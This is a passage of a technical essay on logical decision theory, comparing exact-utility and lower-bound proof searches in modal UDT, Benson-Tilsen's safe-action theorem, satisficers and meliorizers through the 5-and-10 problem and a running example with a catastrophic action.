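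To turn modal UDT into a lower-bound search, we replace Uⱼ inside every box of its formula with U₁ ∨ … ∨ Uⱼ, which means "outcome j or a better one occurs". All variables are still inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem applies and we can calculate by worlds as before. For the worst outcome on the list, the disjunction covers every possibility, so PA proves it for any action. The search therefore always finds a proof, and the agent never needs its default action. If the search finds no better bound for any action, the agent takes action 1 because it checks that action first.

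### The exact search takes the catastrophe

Let S be action 1 and C be action 2. The exact search checks six sentences in this order: S yields 10, C yields 10, S yields 8, C yields 8, S yields −100, C yields −100. At each world, it stops at the first sentence that holds at all lower worlds. S is worth 8 at world 0 and 10 at every higher world.

At world 0 every sentence counts as proved. The search stops at the first question, and the agent takes S and gets 8.

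At world 1, what is provable depends only on world 0. The agent took S at world 0 and got 8, so "S yields 10" fails there. "C yields 10" holds there because the agent did not take C, so at world 1 the agent takes C and gets −100.

At world 2, "C yields 10" has also failed, since the agent tried C at world 1. The next sentence is "S yields 8". It was true at world 0 and vacuously true at world 1, where the agent did not take S, so the agent takes S. But S yields 10 at world 2, so taking S there makes the sentence false.

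At world 3, no exact value for S is left, because 10 failed at world 0, 8 at world 2, and −100 at both. For C, 10 and 8 failed at world 1, but the last of the six sentences, "C yields −100", has held at every world so far. The agent therefore takes C. This changes none of the six answers, so it also takes C at every higher world and in reality.

We can show without using worlds that PA cannot prove that S yields 8. If PA did prove it, the search would stop at 8 or earlier, and by the soundness argument the agent would get at least 8. The agent can get that much only by taking S. But S yields 10, so PA would have proved something false.

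The agent still gets what modal UDT guarantees, the best outcome that any action provably leads to, but −100 is the only such outcome. The problem violates Slepnev's condition for a fair problem, that PA can prove some outcome for every action, and without this condition the guarantee may be very weak. The calculation depends only on the order of the utilities, not their size. The agent would still take C if C were worth minus a million, whether S were worth 10 or 9.999.

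### The lower-bound search takes S

Now the agent tries to prove lower bounds of 10, 8 and −100, again checking S before C. Nothing changes at worlds 0 and 1. At world 2, neither action has a provable bound of 10, so the agent checks whether S yields at least 8. This holds at every world, whatever the agent does there, so the agent takes S. It gets 10, which is consistent with "at least 8", so the proof is still available at world 3 and every world above.

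| World | Exact search stops at | Choice and utility | Lower-bound search stops at | Choice and utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S → U = 10 | S, 8 | S → U ≥ 10 | S, 8 |
| 1 | C → U = 10 | C, −100 | C → U ≥ 10 | C, −100 |
| 2 | S → U = 8 | S, 10 | S → U ≥ 8 | S, 10 |
| 3 and above | C → U = −100 | C, −100 | S → U ≥ 8 | S, 10 |

The two searches first differ at world 3. By then the exact search has discarded everything PA proves about S, because none of it gives an exact utility. An exact search will therefore accept a proved catastrophe over a good outcome whose exact utility it cannot prove. A search for lower bounds can use partial information, so the agent avoids −100 even though it doesn't know whether it will get 8 or 10.

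The exact search would also take S if it tested C first, for reasons the next section explains, or if we added Con(PA) to its axioms, since it could then prove that S yields 10. Merging 10 and 8 into a single outcome called "good" would work too, but the designer would have to know beforehand which differences PA can't settle, and the agent would ignore the difference between 10 and 8 even where it could prove which action yields which. With a lower-bound search, the designer doesn't need to know this beforehand, and the agent still tries 10 before 8.

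### Why lower bounds are safe and upper bounds are not

Lower bounds entered this literature for a different reason. The post *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* responds to the 2011 oracle agent of Slepnev (cousin_it). If utilities are real numbers, that agent may be unable to tell which of its proved utilities is highest, because whether two real numbers are equal is undecidable in general, even with an oracle. The post proposes searching instead for proofs that an action yields at least u, where u is a rational number written in a standard form. The agent can always compare two such numbers. If one action yields π and the other yields 3, a proof that the first yields at least 3.1 is enough to rank it higher.

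The post justifies the method by the same soundness argument that applies to exact values. An agent that acts on a proved bound gets at least that much. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves that taking the closed box alone yields at least 1,000,000. The agent therefore acts on a bound at least that high and gets at least 1,000,000, which is possible only if it takes the closed box alone.

This argument also limits how much the agent can lose. If the best action is worth v and PA can prove that it is worth at least v − d, the agent gets at least v − d, whichever action it takes. In the running example, v is 10 and d is 2, and the agent happens to lose nothing. The exact search has no such limit. It loses 110 in the same problem and would lose more if C were worse.

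A comment under the post suggests that the agent should prove upper bounds too, giving an interval for each action's utility, and act once the intervals no longer overlap. The author replies that this was the first idea that came to mind and that it doesn't work. Suppose the agent quickly proves that it will not take the closed box alone. It can then prove that taking the closed box alone yields between 0 and 0, and that taking both boxes yields exactly 1,000. Every proof is valid and the intervals don't overlap, so the agent takes both boxes.

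The upper end of the first interval causes the failure because it makes the action look bad, so the agent never tries it, as in the 5-and-10 problem. Another comment notes that the chicken rule would prevent this. An agent that uses only lower bounds does not need the rule, and one commenter thought this was the more valuable feature of the proposal.

### What a lower bound leaves out

A lower-bound search ranks each action by the worst result that PA cannot exclude, which can make the agent too cautious. If we add a third action, D, that yields exactly 9, and put it after S, PA proves a bound of 9 for D but only 8 for S. The agent therefore takes D and gets 9, although S would have given it 10. The loss is small, consistent with the limit above.

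It is larger when PA can prove little about S. Suppose S yields 10 if PA is consistent and −200 otherwise, while C still yields −100. The thresholds are now 10, −100 and −200. With S first, the agent again takes S at world 0, where it yields −200, and C at world 1. At world 2 neither action provably yields at least 10. "S yields at least −100" isn't provable there either, because it failed at world 0, but "C yields at least −100" holds at every world. The agent therefore takes C from world 2 up, so in reality it gets −100 when it could have had 10.

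If the bad case of S is exactly as bad as C, the two actions have the same provable lower bound, −100, and the agent takes S only because S comes first in its list. Lower bounds protect the agent from a provable catastrophe only if PA can prove that some alternative is better.

### Lower bounds on expected value

All the problems considered so far are deterministic, but the same search can handle chance. Slepnev's slides include the absent-minded driver, who must continue at one intersection and exit at the next but cannot tell which of the two he is at. He sees a coin flip at each intersection and decides in advance what to do on heads and on tails. The two flips have four equally likely outcomes. The agent looks for a strategy that provably gets him home in all four cases, then for one that does so in exactly three, and so on. The number of cases plays the role of expected utility, so the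 agent is again trying to prove an exact utility. The best strategies, such as continuing on heads and exiting on tails, succeed in one case out of four.

With four cases, one can just count. In a comment under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Abram Demski pointed out that this becomes unrealistic in very complicated situations, where expected values are often intractable and must be approximated. An agent may know all the exact probabilities and still be unable to work out the sum. Demski called this a sort of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about something that already follows from what one knows. He suggested that the agent look for lower bounds on expected values instead of exact values, and otherwise choose the best action and break ties as before.

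Partial calculations then become useful. If an action has a one-half chance of yielding 10, and PA can prove only that it otherwise yields between 0 and 10, PA can't prove the exact expected value but can prove that it is at least 5. The agent can prefer this action to one that provably yields at least 4.

Demski expected the change to cover many more cases, but he still felt the method was potentially unrealistic because it doesn't use existing approaches to logical uncertainty. The modified problem above, in which S yields 10 or −200, shows what such an approach could add. An agent that assigned probability p to the consistency of PA would value S at 10p − 200(1 − p), which exceeds −100 when p is above about 0.48. Most mathematicians would put p very close to 1 and take S. The lower-bound search doesn't use p, so it treats a sentence that nearly everyone believes the same way as one that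 nobody has any reason to believe, if PA proves neither.

In a second comment Demski sketched a more ambitious version. The agent has a prior probability distribution over all programs that might be its universe, and it looks for proofs that an action achieves at least a certain expected utility. Unlike AIXI, a model of an ideal learning agent, it needs no special interface between itself and the program. One would still have to specify the utility of each program, which Demski called a non-obvious procedure. The number of outcomes is also no longer finite, so provability logic can't replace the oracle, and the agent has to search for a bounded time and take the action with the highest utility proved by then.

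### Finding the highest bound with few questions

Downward closure also makes the search shorter. Suppose there are 1,000 possible utilities and two actions. A search that works down from the highest utility may need about 2,000 oracle queries to find a provable sentence.

An agent can find lower bounds faster with a binary search. Suppose the thresholds for one action are numbered from 1, the highest, to 1,000, the lowest. Because of downward closure, the provable thresholds form an unbroken block at the bottom of the list, so the agent only has to find where the block begins. It first checks whether threshold 500 is provable. If it is, the block begins somewhere from 1 to 500, and if not, somewhere from 501 to 1,000. Each further check cuts the remaining range by about half, so ten checks are enough for one action and twenty for two. The agent then takes the action with the higher bound,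 or the first action if the bounds are equal.

Changing the program does not change the choice, as with Slepnev's collecting agent. PA can prove that a utility of at least some value is also at least any smaller value, so the formulas for halving and descending are equivalent.

The trick fails if the agent searches only for proofs of exact values. If PA does not prove that an action yields exactly 500, the agent learns nothing about whether PA proves 499 or 501, so it has to try the values one at a time. An agent that wants an exact value would do better to find the highest provable lower bound first and then test only that value.

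### Leaving the action out of the sentence

A comment under *a closer look at modal bargaining agents* suggests leaving the action out of the statement to be proved. The agent has a sequence of actions and utilities. At stage n, it tries to prove a statement about "U ≥ uₙ", and if it succeeds, it takes action aₙ. The commenter found this omission intriguing but was unsure whether the idea would work and had not yet tried it in a program that checks modal formulas.

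A simplified version does work on the running example. Let the agent take S if PA proves U ≥ 10, take S if PA proves U ≥ 8, and otherwise take C. At world 0 it takes S and gets 8. At world 1, U ≥ 10 has failed but U ≥ 8 has held, so it takes S again, and the same happens at every higher world. The agent never takes C, not even at world 1, because a sentence without "if I take C" cannot become true merely because the agent doesn't take C. The proof of U ≥ 8 is self-fulfilling, like that of a Henkin sentence. Utility is at least 8 because the agent takes S, and the agent takes S because PA proves that utility is at least 8.

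The drawback is that somebody has to match actions with thresholds. If the list pairs U ≥ 8 with C, a proof of U ≥ 8 would make the agent take C and get −100, so no such proof exists. Adding S as a second candidate for the same threshold does not help, because the agent would still have to prove the same sentence.

The comment's own, more complicated test requires PA to prove that U ≥ uₙ is provable at level n but not at level n − 1. If the levels stand for increasingly strong proof systems, starting with PA, the test can't succeed. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that some sentence is unprovable would also prove that the system is consistent. PA would then have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. If the levels stand for limits on proof length, this obstacle doesn't arise, because PA can check every proof up to a given length and confirm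 that none proves the sentence.

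## How the order of search changes the choice

Modal UDT tries the utilities from best to worst, and for each utility it tries the actions in numerical order. An agent that evaluates its actions one at a time, like the oracle agent of 2011, also needs an ordered list of guesses for each action, and these lists can differ. The order of the utilities, the order of the actions within one utility level, and the order of the guesses for each action can all change what the agent does, though for different reasons.

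### Searching from the worst outcome upwards

If the outer loop of modal UDT is reversed, the agent tries the lowest utility first and still acts on the first proof it finds. In the running example, it starts with −100. The sentence "C yields −100" follows from the source code of the universe, so the search ends at this level. If the agent tests S first, the only sentence it tests before this one is "S yields −100". PA does not prove that sentence. If it did, the agent would take S and, because PA is sound, get −100, but S never yields less than 8. The agent therefore takes C whichever action it tests first.

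If the agent tests C first, it takes C at every world, so PA proves that it does not take S. PA then proves every implication about S, including "S yields 10". The agent never checks for a proof of that implication, because its search has already stopped at −100.

The soundness argument for modal UDT shows that the agent gets the utility at which its search stops, whatever order it searches the utilities in. An agent that searches in descending order therefore gets the best outcome that any action provably leads to, and one that searches in ascending order gets the worst. With the two banknotes and the utilities 0, 5 and 10, the ascending agent cannot stop at 0, because neither action yields 0. It stops at 5 and takes the 5, whichever action it checks first. The agent in the original 5-and-10 problem takes the 5 because of a spurious proof, but the ascending agent acts on the true statement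 that taking the 5 yields 5.

The program uses the size of the utilities only to set the order in which the agent tries them, so that order is in effect the agent's preference order. If the list ran 5, 10, 0, the agent would behave as if 5 were the best outcome. The order would not matter if the agent collected all the proofs before acting, as Slepnev's version of modal UDT does.

With lower bounds, the ascending search is even less useful. Its first threshold is −100, the minimum, and the agent can prove that every action yields at least that much. It therefore takes the first action on its list after a single proof search, as it would in any other problem. Here the agent gets 10 if that action is S and −100 if it is C.

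### The order of actions within one level

In a descending search, the order of actions usually matters much less. If PA can prove the true utility of every action, modal UDT gets the highest of these utilities whatever the order of the inner loop. The order only determines which action it takes if several share the highest utility. With the banknotes, testing the 10 before the 5 changed what PA could prove about the agent, but the agent took the 10 either way.

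This depends on PA being able to prove what the best action yields. In the running example PA may not be able to, and there the order of actions matters a great deal. It helps to look first at agents that evaluate each action separately, because a theorem shows exactly how the order affects their choice.

### Who decides which proof comes first

Without the chicken rule, an agent that looks for only one utility per action can make a choice that depends on which proof it finds first. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objected to one proposed way of filtering out spurious proofs. The commenter said that any guarantee would then depend on the details of how the formal system enumerates its proofs, and that nobody knew how to discuss those details formally.

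Slepnev's March 2012 post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* gives an extreme case of this dependence. The agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If it is a valid proof that a certain action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works on the problem by its own means. A malicious proof searcher can then give the agent a valid but spurious proof, which the agent's check will not reject because the proof contains no mistake.

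Benson-Tilsen made the problem tractable by fixing the order of the questions in the agent's source code, where proofs in PA can refer to it, and having an oracle answer the questions. The order in which proofs in PA are enumerated then no longer matters.

### Benson-Tilsen's model

The universe is essentially a table. It checks which of the actions a₁, …, aₙ the agent takes and pays the utility listed for that action, uᵢ for action aᵢ. For each action the agent has its own list of distinct utilities to try. It has no chicken rule, and it proceeds in two steps:

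1. For each action aᵢ, go through its list and ask the oracle whether PA proves "if I take aᵢ, utility is y" for each y in turn. At the first "yes", store the pair (aᵢ, y) and move on to the next action.
2. Take the action with the highest stored utility. If several actions tie, take the one with the highest number.

Benson-Tilsen assumes that the universe is behavioural and transparent. Behavioural means that any two agents that take the same action get the same utility. Transparent means that, for every action aᵢ, PA proves that if this agent takes aᵢ, utility is uᵢ. Transparency ensures that the agent finds a proof for every action, so it stores exactly one pair for each, and no search runs forever even if the list of utilities is infinite.

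Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that in a behavioural universe the agent could ask what an arbitrary policy would earn, instead of asking about its own action, and get correct answers. He keeps the self-referential question because he is interested in agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and such an agent has to reason about what follows from its own output.

### Only two entries on each list matter

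Let fᵢ be the first utility on the list for action aᵢ. A lemma shows that the agent stores either fᵢ or the true utility uᵢ for this action, whatever else is on the list.

By transparency, PA proves that aᵢ yields uᵢ, so the search for aᵢ stops at uᵢ or earlier. Suppose it stops earlier, at some other utility y. Then PA proves two different utilities for aᵢ, which is possible only if PA refutes aᵢ. In that case PA proves every utility for aᵢ, including fᵢ. The oracle therefore answers "yes" to the first question, so y is fᵢ.

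So for each action, the agent stores the first guess if PA refutes the action and the true utility otherwise. PA can also prove this, which the next step requires.

### Domination and the Löbian step

We need a way to compare stored values that includes the tie-break. Say that one value beats another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the action with the higher number. One action is above another if its true utility beats the other's. Benson-Tilsen's central definition is the following:

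Action aₖ **dominates** action aᵢ if both uₖ and fₖ beat fᵢ.

If the agent stores only the first guess for aᵢ, it prefers aₖ to aᵢ whichever of aₖ's two values it stores. The definition does not include the true utility of aᵢ.

If aₖ dominates aᵢ, the agent never takes aᵢ, even if aᵢ is much better. The proof uses Löb's theorem in the same way as the 5-and-10 problem. Write ¬aᵢ for "the agent does not take aᵢ", and reason inside PA:

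- Assume □¬aᵢ, that PA proves ¬aᵢ.
- The oracle then says "yes" to the first question about aᵢ, so the agent stores fᵢ.
- By the lemma, the agent stores either fₖ or uₖ for aₖ, and both beat fᵢ.
- So the agent does not take aᵢ.

So PA proves □¬aᵢ→¬aᵢ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ¬aᵢ without the assumption, and since PA is sound, the agent does not take aᵢ. The agent rejects aᵢ because of a guess that it would have corrected had it not rejected aᵢ.

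For the converse, suppose the agent takes aₖ although some action aᵢ is above it. The agent stores the true utility uₖ for aₖ, because PA is sound and so cannot prove that the agent doesn't take aₖ. If it had also stored uᵢ for aᵢ, it would have preferred aᵢ. So it stored fᵢ instead, and uₖ beats fᵢ, which is half of what domination requires.

For the other half, suppose fₖ did not beat fᵢ. PA can confirm that the agent stores fᵢ, since it can check the proof behind the oracle's "yes". Assume inside PA that □¬aₖ. The agent then stores fₖ for aₖ, which loses to fᵢ, so it does not take aₖ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ¬aₖ, which is false because the agent does take aₖ. So fₖ beats fᵢ, and aₖ dominates aᵢ.

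Benson-Tilsen calls an action safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it. The two arguments together show that whatever action the agent takes is safe. There can't be two safe actions, because the lower one would dominate the higher one, and then the higher one would not be safe. This proves the theorem that there is exactly one safe action and the agent takes it.

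With only two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first guess for the better action is lower than both the first guess for the worse action and the worse action's true utility.

### The banknotes with different guesses

We can find the safe action quickly by working up through the worlds. At any world, PA counts as refuting an action if the agent has not taken it at any lower world. The agent therefore stores the first guess for every action it has not yet taken and the true utility for every action it has. We start at world 0 with the first guesses, find which action the agent takes, and replace that action's guess with its true utility for the next world. Once the agent takes an action for the second time, the stored values stop changing, and it takes that action at all higher worlds and in reality.

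Suppose the first guess is 7 for taking the 5 and 0 for taking the 10. Neither action yields 7, but an agent's list can contain utilities that its universe never produces. At world 0 the agent compares 7 with 0 and takes the 5. At world 1 it stores the true utility, 5, for taking the 5 but still has only the guess of 0 for taking the 10, so it takes the 5 again, as it does at every later world. Taking the 5 dominates taking the 10 because 5 and 7 are both greater than 0.

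The agent keeps taking the 5 because its first guess for taking the 10 is 0. Its first guess of 7 for taking the 5 is also wrong, but the agent replaces it with the correct value, and a first guess of 5 or 1 would lead to the same result. If we raise the first guess for the 10 to 6, the agent still takes the 5 at world 0, but at world 1 it compares 5 with 6 and takes the 10. From then on it has the true utility for both actions and keeps taking the 10.

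Suppose that both lists run through 0, 5 and 10, with the lowest first. Both first guesses are 0, so the choice at world 0 depends on the tie-break. If ties go to the 5, the agent takes the 5 at world 0. At world 1 it compares a true utility of 5 with a guess of 0 for the 10, so it never takes the 10. If ties go to the 10, the agent takes the 10 at world 0 and never takes the 5. The true utilities are the same in both cases, so the agent's choice depends entirely on how the designer numbered the actions.

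| First guess for the 5 | First guess for the 10 | Ties go to | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | either | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | either | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | the 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | the 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

This differs from the ascending version of modal UDT, which takes the 5 whatever the order of actions. Modal UDT acts as soon as it finds a proof, while Benson-Tilsen's agent first stores a value for each action and then picks the highest. Even with its lists in the worst order, Benson-Tilsen's agent still tries to maximise, and it can succeed if it happens to start with the right action.

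With more than two actions, the agent can also end up with an outcome that is neither the best nor the worst. Suppose three actions have true utilities 5, 8 and 10 and first guesses 9, 7 and 6. At world 0 the agent takes the first action because its guess of 9 is the highest. At world 1 it compares 5, 7 and 6 and takes the second action. At world 2 it compares 5, 8 and 6, so it takes the second action again and gets 8. The agent recovers from its high guess for the first action, but it never tries the third, which is the best, because its guess for that action is too low.

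Benson-Tilsen gives another method, which goes through the actions once and keeps the better of each pair. An action is better if it dominates the other, or if neither dominates and it is above the other. He shows that this relation is transitive, so the action left at the end is the safe one. In the example, the second action replaces the first and is then kept over the third, which it dominates.

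### Which lists are always safe

A designer who knew the true utilities could choose suitable first guesses for each problem, but then there would be no need for an agent. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks which lists guarantee the best available utility whatever utilities the table contains. Starting every list with the symbol ∞ is enough, because no true utility exceeds ∞, so no action can dominate a better one. Starting with the highest possible utility, if there is one, also works.

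The corollary to his theorem states that nothing else works. Suppose action aᵢ has the lowest first guess, fᵢ, and fᵢ is below some possible utility y. If another action aₖ has true utility uₖ = y, then fₖ and uₖ are both higher than fᵢ, so aₖ dominates aᵢ and the agent never takes aᵢ. But the true utility of aᵢ "may be arbitrarily large", in which case the agent misses the best action.

MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced the paper, states the result as follows: playing chicken with the universe is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for this class of simple agents. A list that starts at the top contains this chicken rule implicitly.

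The last step of the proof requires a possible utility higher than y. Such a utility always exists if there is no highest utility. If there is a highest utility, y may equal it, and then the corollary has exceptions. For example, suppose the only possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and there are two actions, with ties going to action 2. If the first guess is 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, the agent always gets the best available result, even though the guess of 5 is below a possible utility.

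Applying the test to two actions shows this. If action 2 is better, the agent goes wrong only if the true utility of action 1 beats a guess of 5. A utility of 5 would not do so, because ties go to action 2, and a utility of 10 would contradict the assumption that action 2 is better. If action 1 is better, the agent goes wrong only if the true utility of action 2 matches a guess of 10, but then action 2 would be at least as good as action 1, which contradicts the assumption that action 1 is better.

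The exceptions are few, so the practical advice is still to start at the highest utility. If any first guess is below the second-highest possible utility, we can construct a problem where the action with the lowest guess gets the highest utility and some other action gets the second-highest. The other action then dominates the first, and the agent does not get the best result. So the first guesses can be at most one level below the highest utility, and even then the tie-break has to be right.

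Benson-Tilsen considers the corollary "some small evidence" that agents that can see every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to cripple their knowledge of themselves. The evidence is limited because it concerns agents that accept the first provable utility for each action. But having the agent collect all the provable utilities for each action and keep the highest would not help much. The agent would store the highest utility on the list for a refuted action, just as if it had started its search there.

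### The running example with C tested first

Modal UDT already starts its search with the best outcome, yet it ended up with the catastrophe in the running example when it tested S before C. If it keeps the exact descending search but tests C first, it looks for proofs of these statements in order: C yields 10, S yields 10, C yields 8, S yields 8, C yields −100, and S yields −100.

At world 0 the agent finds a proof of every sentence, so it acts on the first one, "C yields 10". It takes C and gets −100, which makes that sentence false, so the agent can't prove it at world 1. "S yields 10" is true at world 0 because the agent did not take S there. At world 1 the agent therefore finds a proof of "S yields 10", takes S and gets 10, so the sentence stays true. It does the same at world 2 and every higher world. In reality it takes S and gets 10.

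S yields 10 if PA is consistent and only 8 if it is inconsistent. Suppose the agent tests C first. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including "C yields 10", and the agent would take C. So if the agent takes S, PA is consistent and S yields 10. This argument is a short proof of "S yields 10" that works in PA without assuming that PA is consistent.

The catastrophic choice at world 0 therefore saves the agent. An agent that tests S first takes S at world 0 and gets 8, which makes "S yields 10" unprovable at every later world.

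### Where the theorem applies

Benson-Tilsen's assumption of transparency concerns what PA can prove about a particular agent in a universe, so whether the assumption holds depends on the agent as well as the universe. For modal UDT with C tested first, PA proves the true utility of both actions, 10 for S and −100 for C. With S tested first, PA does not prove the true utility of S, even though the universe and the actual utilities are the same.

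The same thing happens with Benson-Tilsen's agent, the subject of the theorem, which stores a value for each action. If both lists are 10, 8 and −100, in that order, both first guesses are now the highest value, so the corollary seems to guarantee the best result.

If ties go to C, the agent takes C at world 0. At world 1 it stores −100 for C and the guess of 10 for S, so it takes S and gets 10. It does the same at every higher world. PA proves that S yields 10, so transparency holds, and the agent takes S, as the theorem predicts.

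If ties go to S, the agent takes S at world 0 and gets 8. At world 1 it stores 8 for S and 10 for C, so it takes C. At world 2 it stores 8 for S and −100 for C, so it takes S, which now yields 10. From world 3 on, each of the three exact values for S has failed at some lower world, so the agent stores only the pair of C with −100 and takes C. Transparency fails here, so the theorem does not apply, and starting both lists at the top does not protect the agent.

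This problem does not arise when the universe is a plain table of utilities, because PA can prove the payoff of each action from the source code, whatever the agent does. But in a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev notes that actions without a provable utility often arise in asymmetric multiplayer games, and says he would be uncomfortable calling his agent optimal in such cases.

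Testing the catastrophic action first doesn't always work either. It works in the running example because world 0 is the only world where S yields 8. If S instead yields 8 when □□⊥ holds and 10 otherwise, then it yields 8 at worlds 0 and 1 and 10 from world 2 on, and it still yields 10 in reality.

With C tested first, the agent again takes C at world 0 and S at world 1, but this time S yields 8 there, so "S yields 10" is false. At world 2 the agent finds a proof that S yields 8, takes S and gets 10, so "S yields 8" is false too. From world 3 on, the first provable sentence is "C yields −100", and the agent takes C. The agent also ends up taking C if it tests S first. An agent that searches for lower bounds takes S in either order, because S yields at least 8 at every world.

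## Thresholds, satisficing and fallback actions

The lower-bound search takes S because PA proves that S yields at least 8. A designer who knew in advance that 8 was good enough could write this number into the program and have the agent take the first action that provably reaches it. Such an agent is a satisficer. It needs no ranking of outcomes and avoids the 5-and-10 problem, but the designer has to choose the number and decide what the agent does if no action provably reaches it.

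### Acting on one proof

The criterion comes from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on tiling agents, which approve the construction of similar successors with the same goals. As Fallenstein restates it, the agent takes an action a only if it has found a proof of a→G, where G is the sentence that the agent achieves its goal. If G is the sentence U ≥ c, the agent is a satisficer with threshold c.

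Fallenstein uses 7 as an example threshold. In the two-banknote problem, PA proves from the code of the universe that taking the 10 yields at least 7. PA can't prove that taking the 5 does, because the agent could then take the 5 and make the proved sentence false. So the agent takes the 10 whichever note it tests first.

According to Fallenstein's analysis, Slepnev's 2010 agent goes wrong because it proves a utility for every action and then compares the utilities. It therefore relies on sentences about actions it will not take, which can be true just because their "if" part is false. A satisficer relies on one sentence, about the action it takes, so the "if" part of that sentence is true. PA may also prove that an action the satisficer avoids leads to bad outcomes, but these proofs do no harm because the satisficer never looks for evidence against an action.

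The drawback is that a satisficer doesn't look for anything better than its threshold. With a threshold of 3, both banknotes qualify, and the agent takes whichever comes first in its list. If one action yields 8 and another yields 10, a satisficer with threshold 8 may take the 8 without checking the other action. It has made no logical mistake, and it gets the outcome it proved it would get.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 paper, calls satisficing too weak and maximisation impossible for an agent with limited resources. Fallenstein explains that a realistic agent usually can't find the best action, much less prove that it is the best. The post mentions another candidate, Jürgen Schmidhuber's rule that a program should replace itself only after proving that the replacement is an improvement, but considers it underspecified. *Understanding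 Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to maximisation and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their own properties over time. It follows Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

### Three thresholds in the running example

Suppose the agent must choose between S and C, tests S first, and has a threshold of 8. At world 0 every sentence counts as proved, so the agent takes S and gets 8. "S yields at least 8" is true at every world, so the agent always takes S, and in reality it gets 10.

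If the threshold is raised to 9, the agent again takes S at world 0 and gets 8, which is now below the threshold, so "S yields at least 9" is no longer provable at world 1. "C yields at least 9" is still provable there, because the agent did not take C at world 0. The agent therefore takes C at world 1 and gets −100, so from world 2 on that sentence is no longer provable either. With no proof about either action, the agent takes its default from then on, and gets 10 if the designer made S the default or −100 if the designer chose C.

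S does meet the higher threshold, since it yields more than 9, but the agent can't prove this. An agent that sets its threshold slightly above what it can prove may therefore end up 110 worse off than one with a lower threshold, and it can't detect this from its proof search.

With a threshold of −100, both actions provably qualify at every world, so the agent takes the first on its list. If C is first, the agent takes it because it has found a correct proof that C yields at least −100.

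The order of testing also matters at a threshold of 9. If the agent tests C first, it takes C at world 0, so it has not yet taken S when it reaches world 1. "S yields at least 9" is therefore still provable at world 1, where the agent takes S and gets 10, and the sentence stays true from then on. The same self-supporting proof let the exact search succeed when it tested C first. The table covers every threshold.

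| Threshold c | S tested first | C tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | default action | default action |
| Above 8, up to 10 | default action | S, 10 |
| Above −100, up to 8 | S, 10 | S, 10 |
| −100 or below | S, 10 | C, −100 |

Only thresholds above −100 and up to 8 are safe regardless of the order and the default. Finding that range requires knowing what PA can prove about S, which the agent should ideally work out for itself.

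### Stopping a descending search early

A descending lower-bound search runs a satisficer with threshold 10, then one with threshold 8, then one with threshold −100, and stops at the first that succeeds. Each satisficer in effect has the next one as its default, and the last always succeeds.

If the designer cuts the search off before the end, the agent needs a default action. In the running example, with S tested first, a search that stops after threshold 10 behaves exactly like the satisficer with threshold 9, and the default determines whether the agent gets 10 or −100. Searching one more level is enough to make the choice safe. The agent in *From halting oracles to modal logic* is an extreme case, because it looks only for proofs of utility 10 and otherwise returns its second action. If S is the first action and C the second, it gets −100 without having proved anything about the action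 it takes.

A cutoff can also help. The exact search with S tested first takes C because "C yields −100" is the only exact result left that it can prove. If we remove the level −100 and make S the default, the search runs as before at worlds 0, 1 and 2, where the agent takes S, C and S. From world 3 on, it finds no proof of 10 or 8 for either action, so it takes the default, S, and gets 10. It no longer acts on the proof that C yields −100. With C as the default, the same cutoff does not help.

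A default action is harmless unless the search reaches it, in which case it may determine what the agent does. Proofs don't help the designer choose the default, so the designer needs some other reason to think it is acceptable. It would then be natural to have the agent depart from the default only for something better.

### Meliorizers

Fallenstein calls an agent a meliorizer if it has a built-in fallback action and takes it unless it finds, within some time limit, a proof that another particular action yields more. This looks like a sensible compromise, since the agent doesn't have to find the best action and doesn't need a fixed threshold, because the fallback provides one.

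The obvious way to program an agent with a fallback action is to have it take the rival action if it can prove that the rival yields m and the fallback yields n, with m greater than n. Fallenstein shows how this fails when the fallback is to take a banknote worth 10 and the rival is to take one worth 5. The agent may prove that taking the 5 yields 5 and that taking the 10 yields 1. It then takes the 5, and the claim that taking the 10 yields 1 is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the 10. Fallenstein adds that Slepnev's construction of an agent with a self-fulfilling spurious proof is easy to adapt to this case.

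If the agent has a provability oracle instead of a time limit, it is certain to make the bad choice, by the same calculation as in the 5-and-10 problem. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's version of that problem was already a meliorizer, since it took the 10 unless it could prove a pair of utilities that favoured the 5.

A meliorizer relies on two proofs, one about the rival action and one about the fallback, and the satisficer's protection covers only the first. The agent takes the rival action, so the proof about it is genuine and the agent gets the 5 it expected. The second proof is unprotected because it leads the agent to give up the fallback.

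In the running example, a meliorizer can abandon a good fallback for a catastrophic action. Let S be the fallback and C the rival, and let the agent consider any whole numbers as utilities, including −200, which neither action yields. At world 0 it takes C. At every later world it can prove that C yields −100, which is correct, and that S yields −200, which holds only because it has never taken S. From this spurious comparison it concludes that C is better by 100, so it takes C. The satisficer with threshold 9 and S as its default found no proof and kept S.

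If the agent could use only the utilities 10, 8 and −100, it would keep S, because none of them is lower than −100. But it would fail again if any lower utility were allowed. Replacing the fallback's exact value with a bound does not help either. To show that a rival is better, the agent needs an upper bound on the fallback, and a spurious upper bound causes the same failure as a spurious value.

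The chicken rule would help in both examples, because it keeps PA from proving that the agent won't take the fallback. PA proves that taking the 10 yields 10 and that S yields at least 8, so if it also proved that the 10 yields 1, or that S yields −200, it would prove that the agent doesn't take that action. Fallenstein's note mentions the chicken rule as one of Slepnev's solutions for agents that maximise, but it doesn't propose a fix for meliorizers.

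### One comparison instead of two proofs

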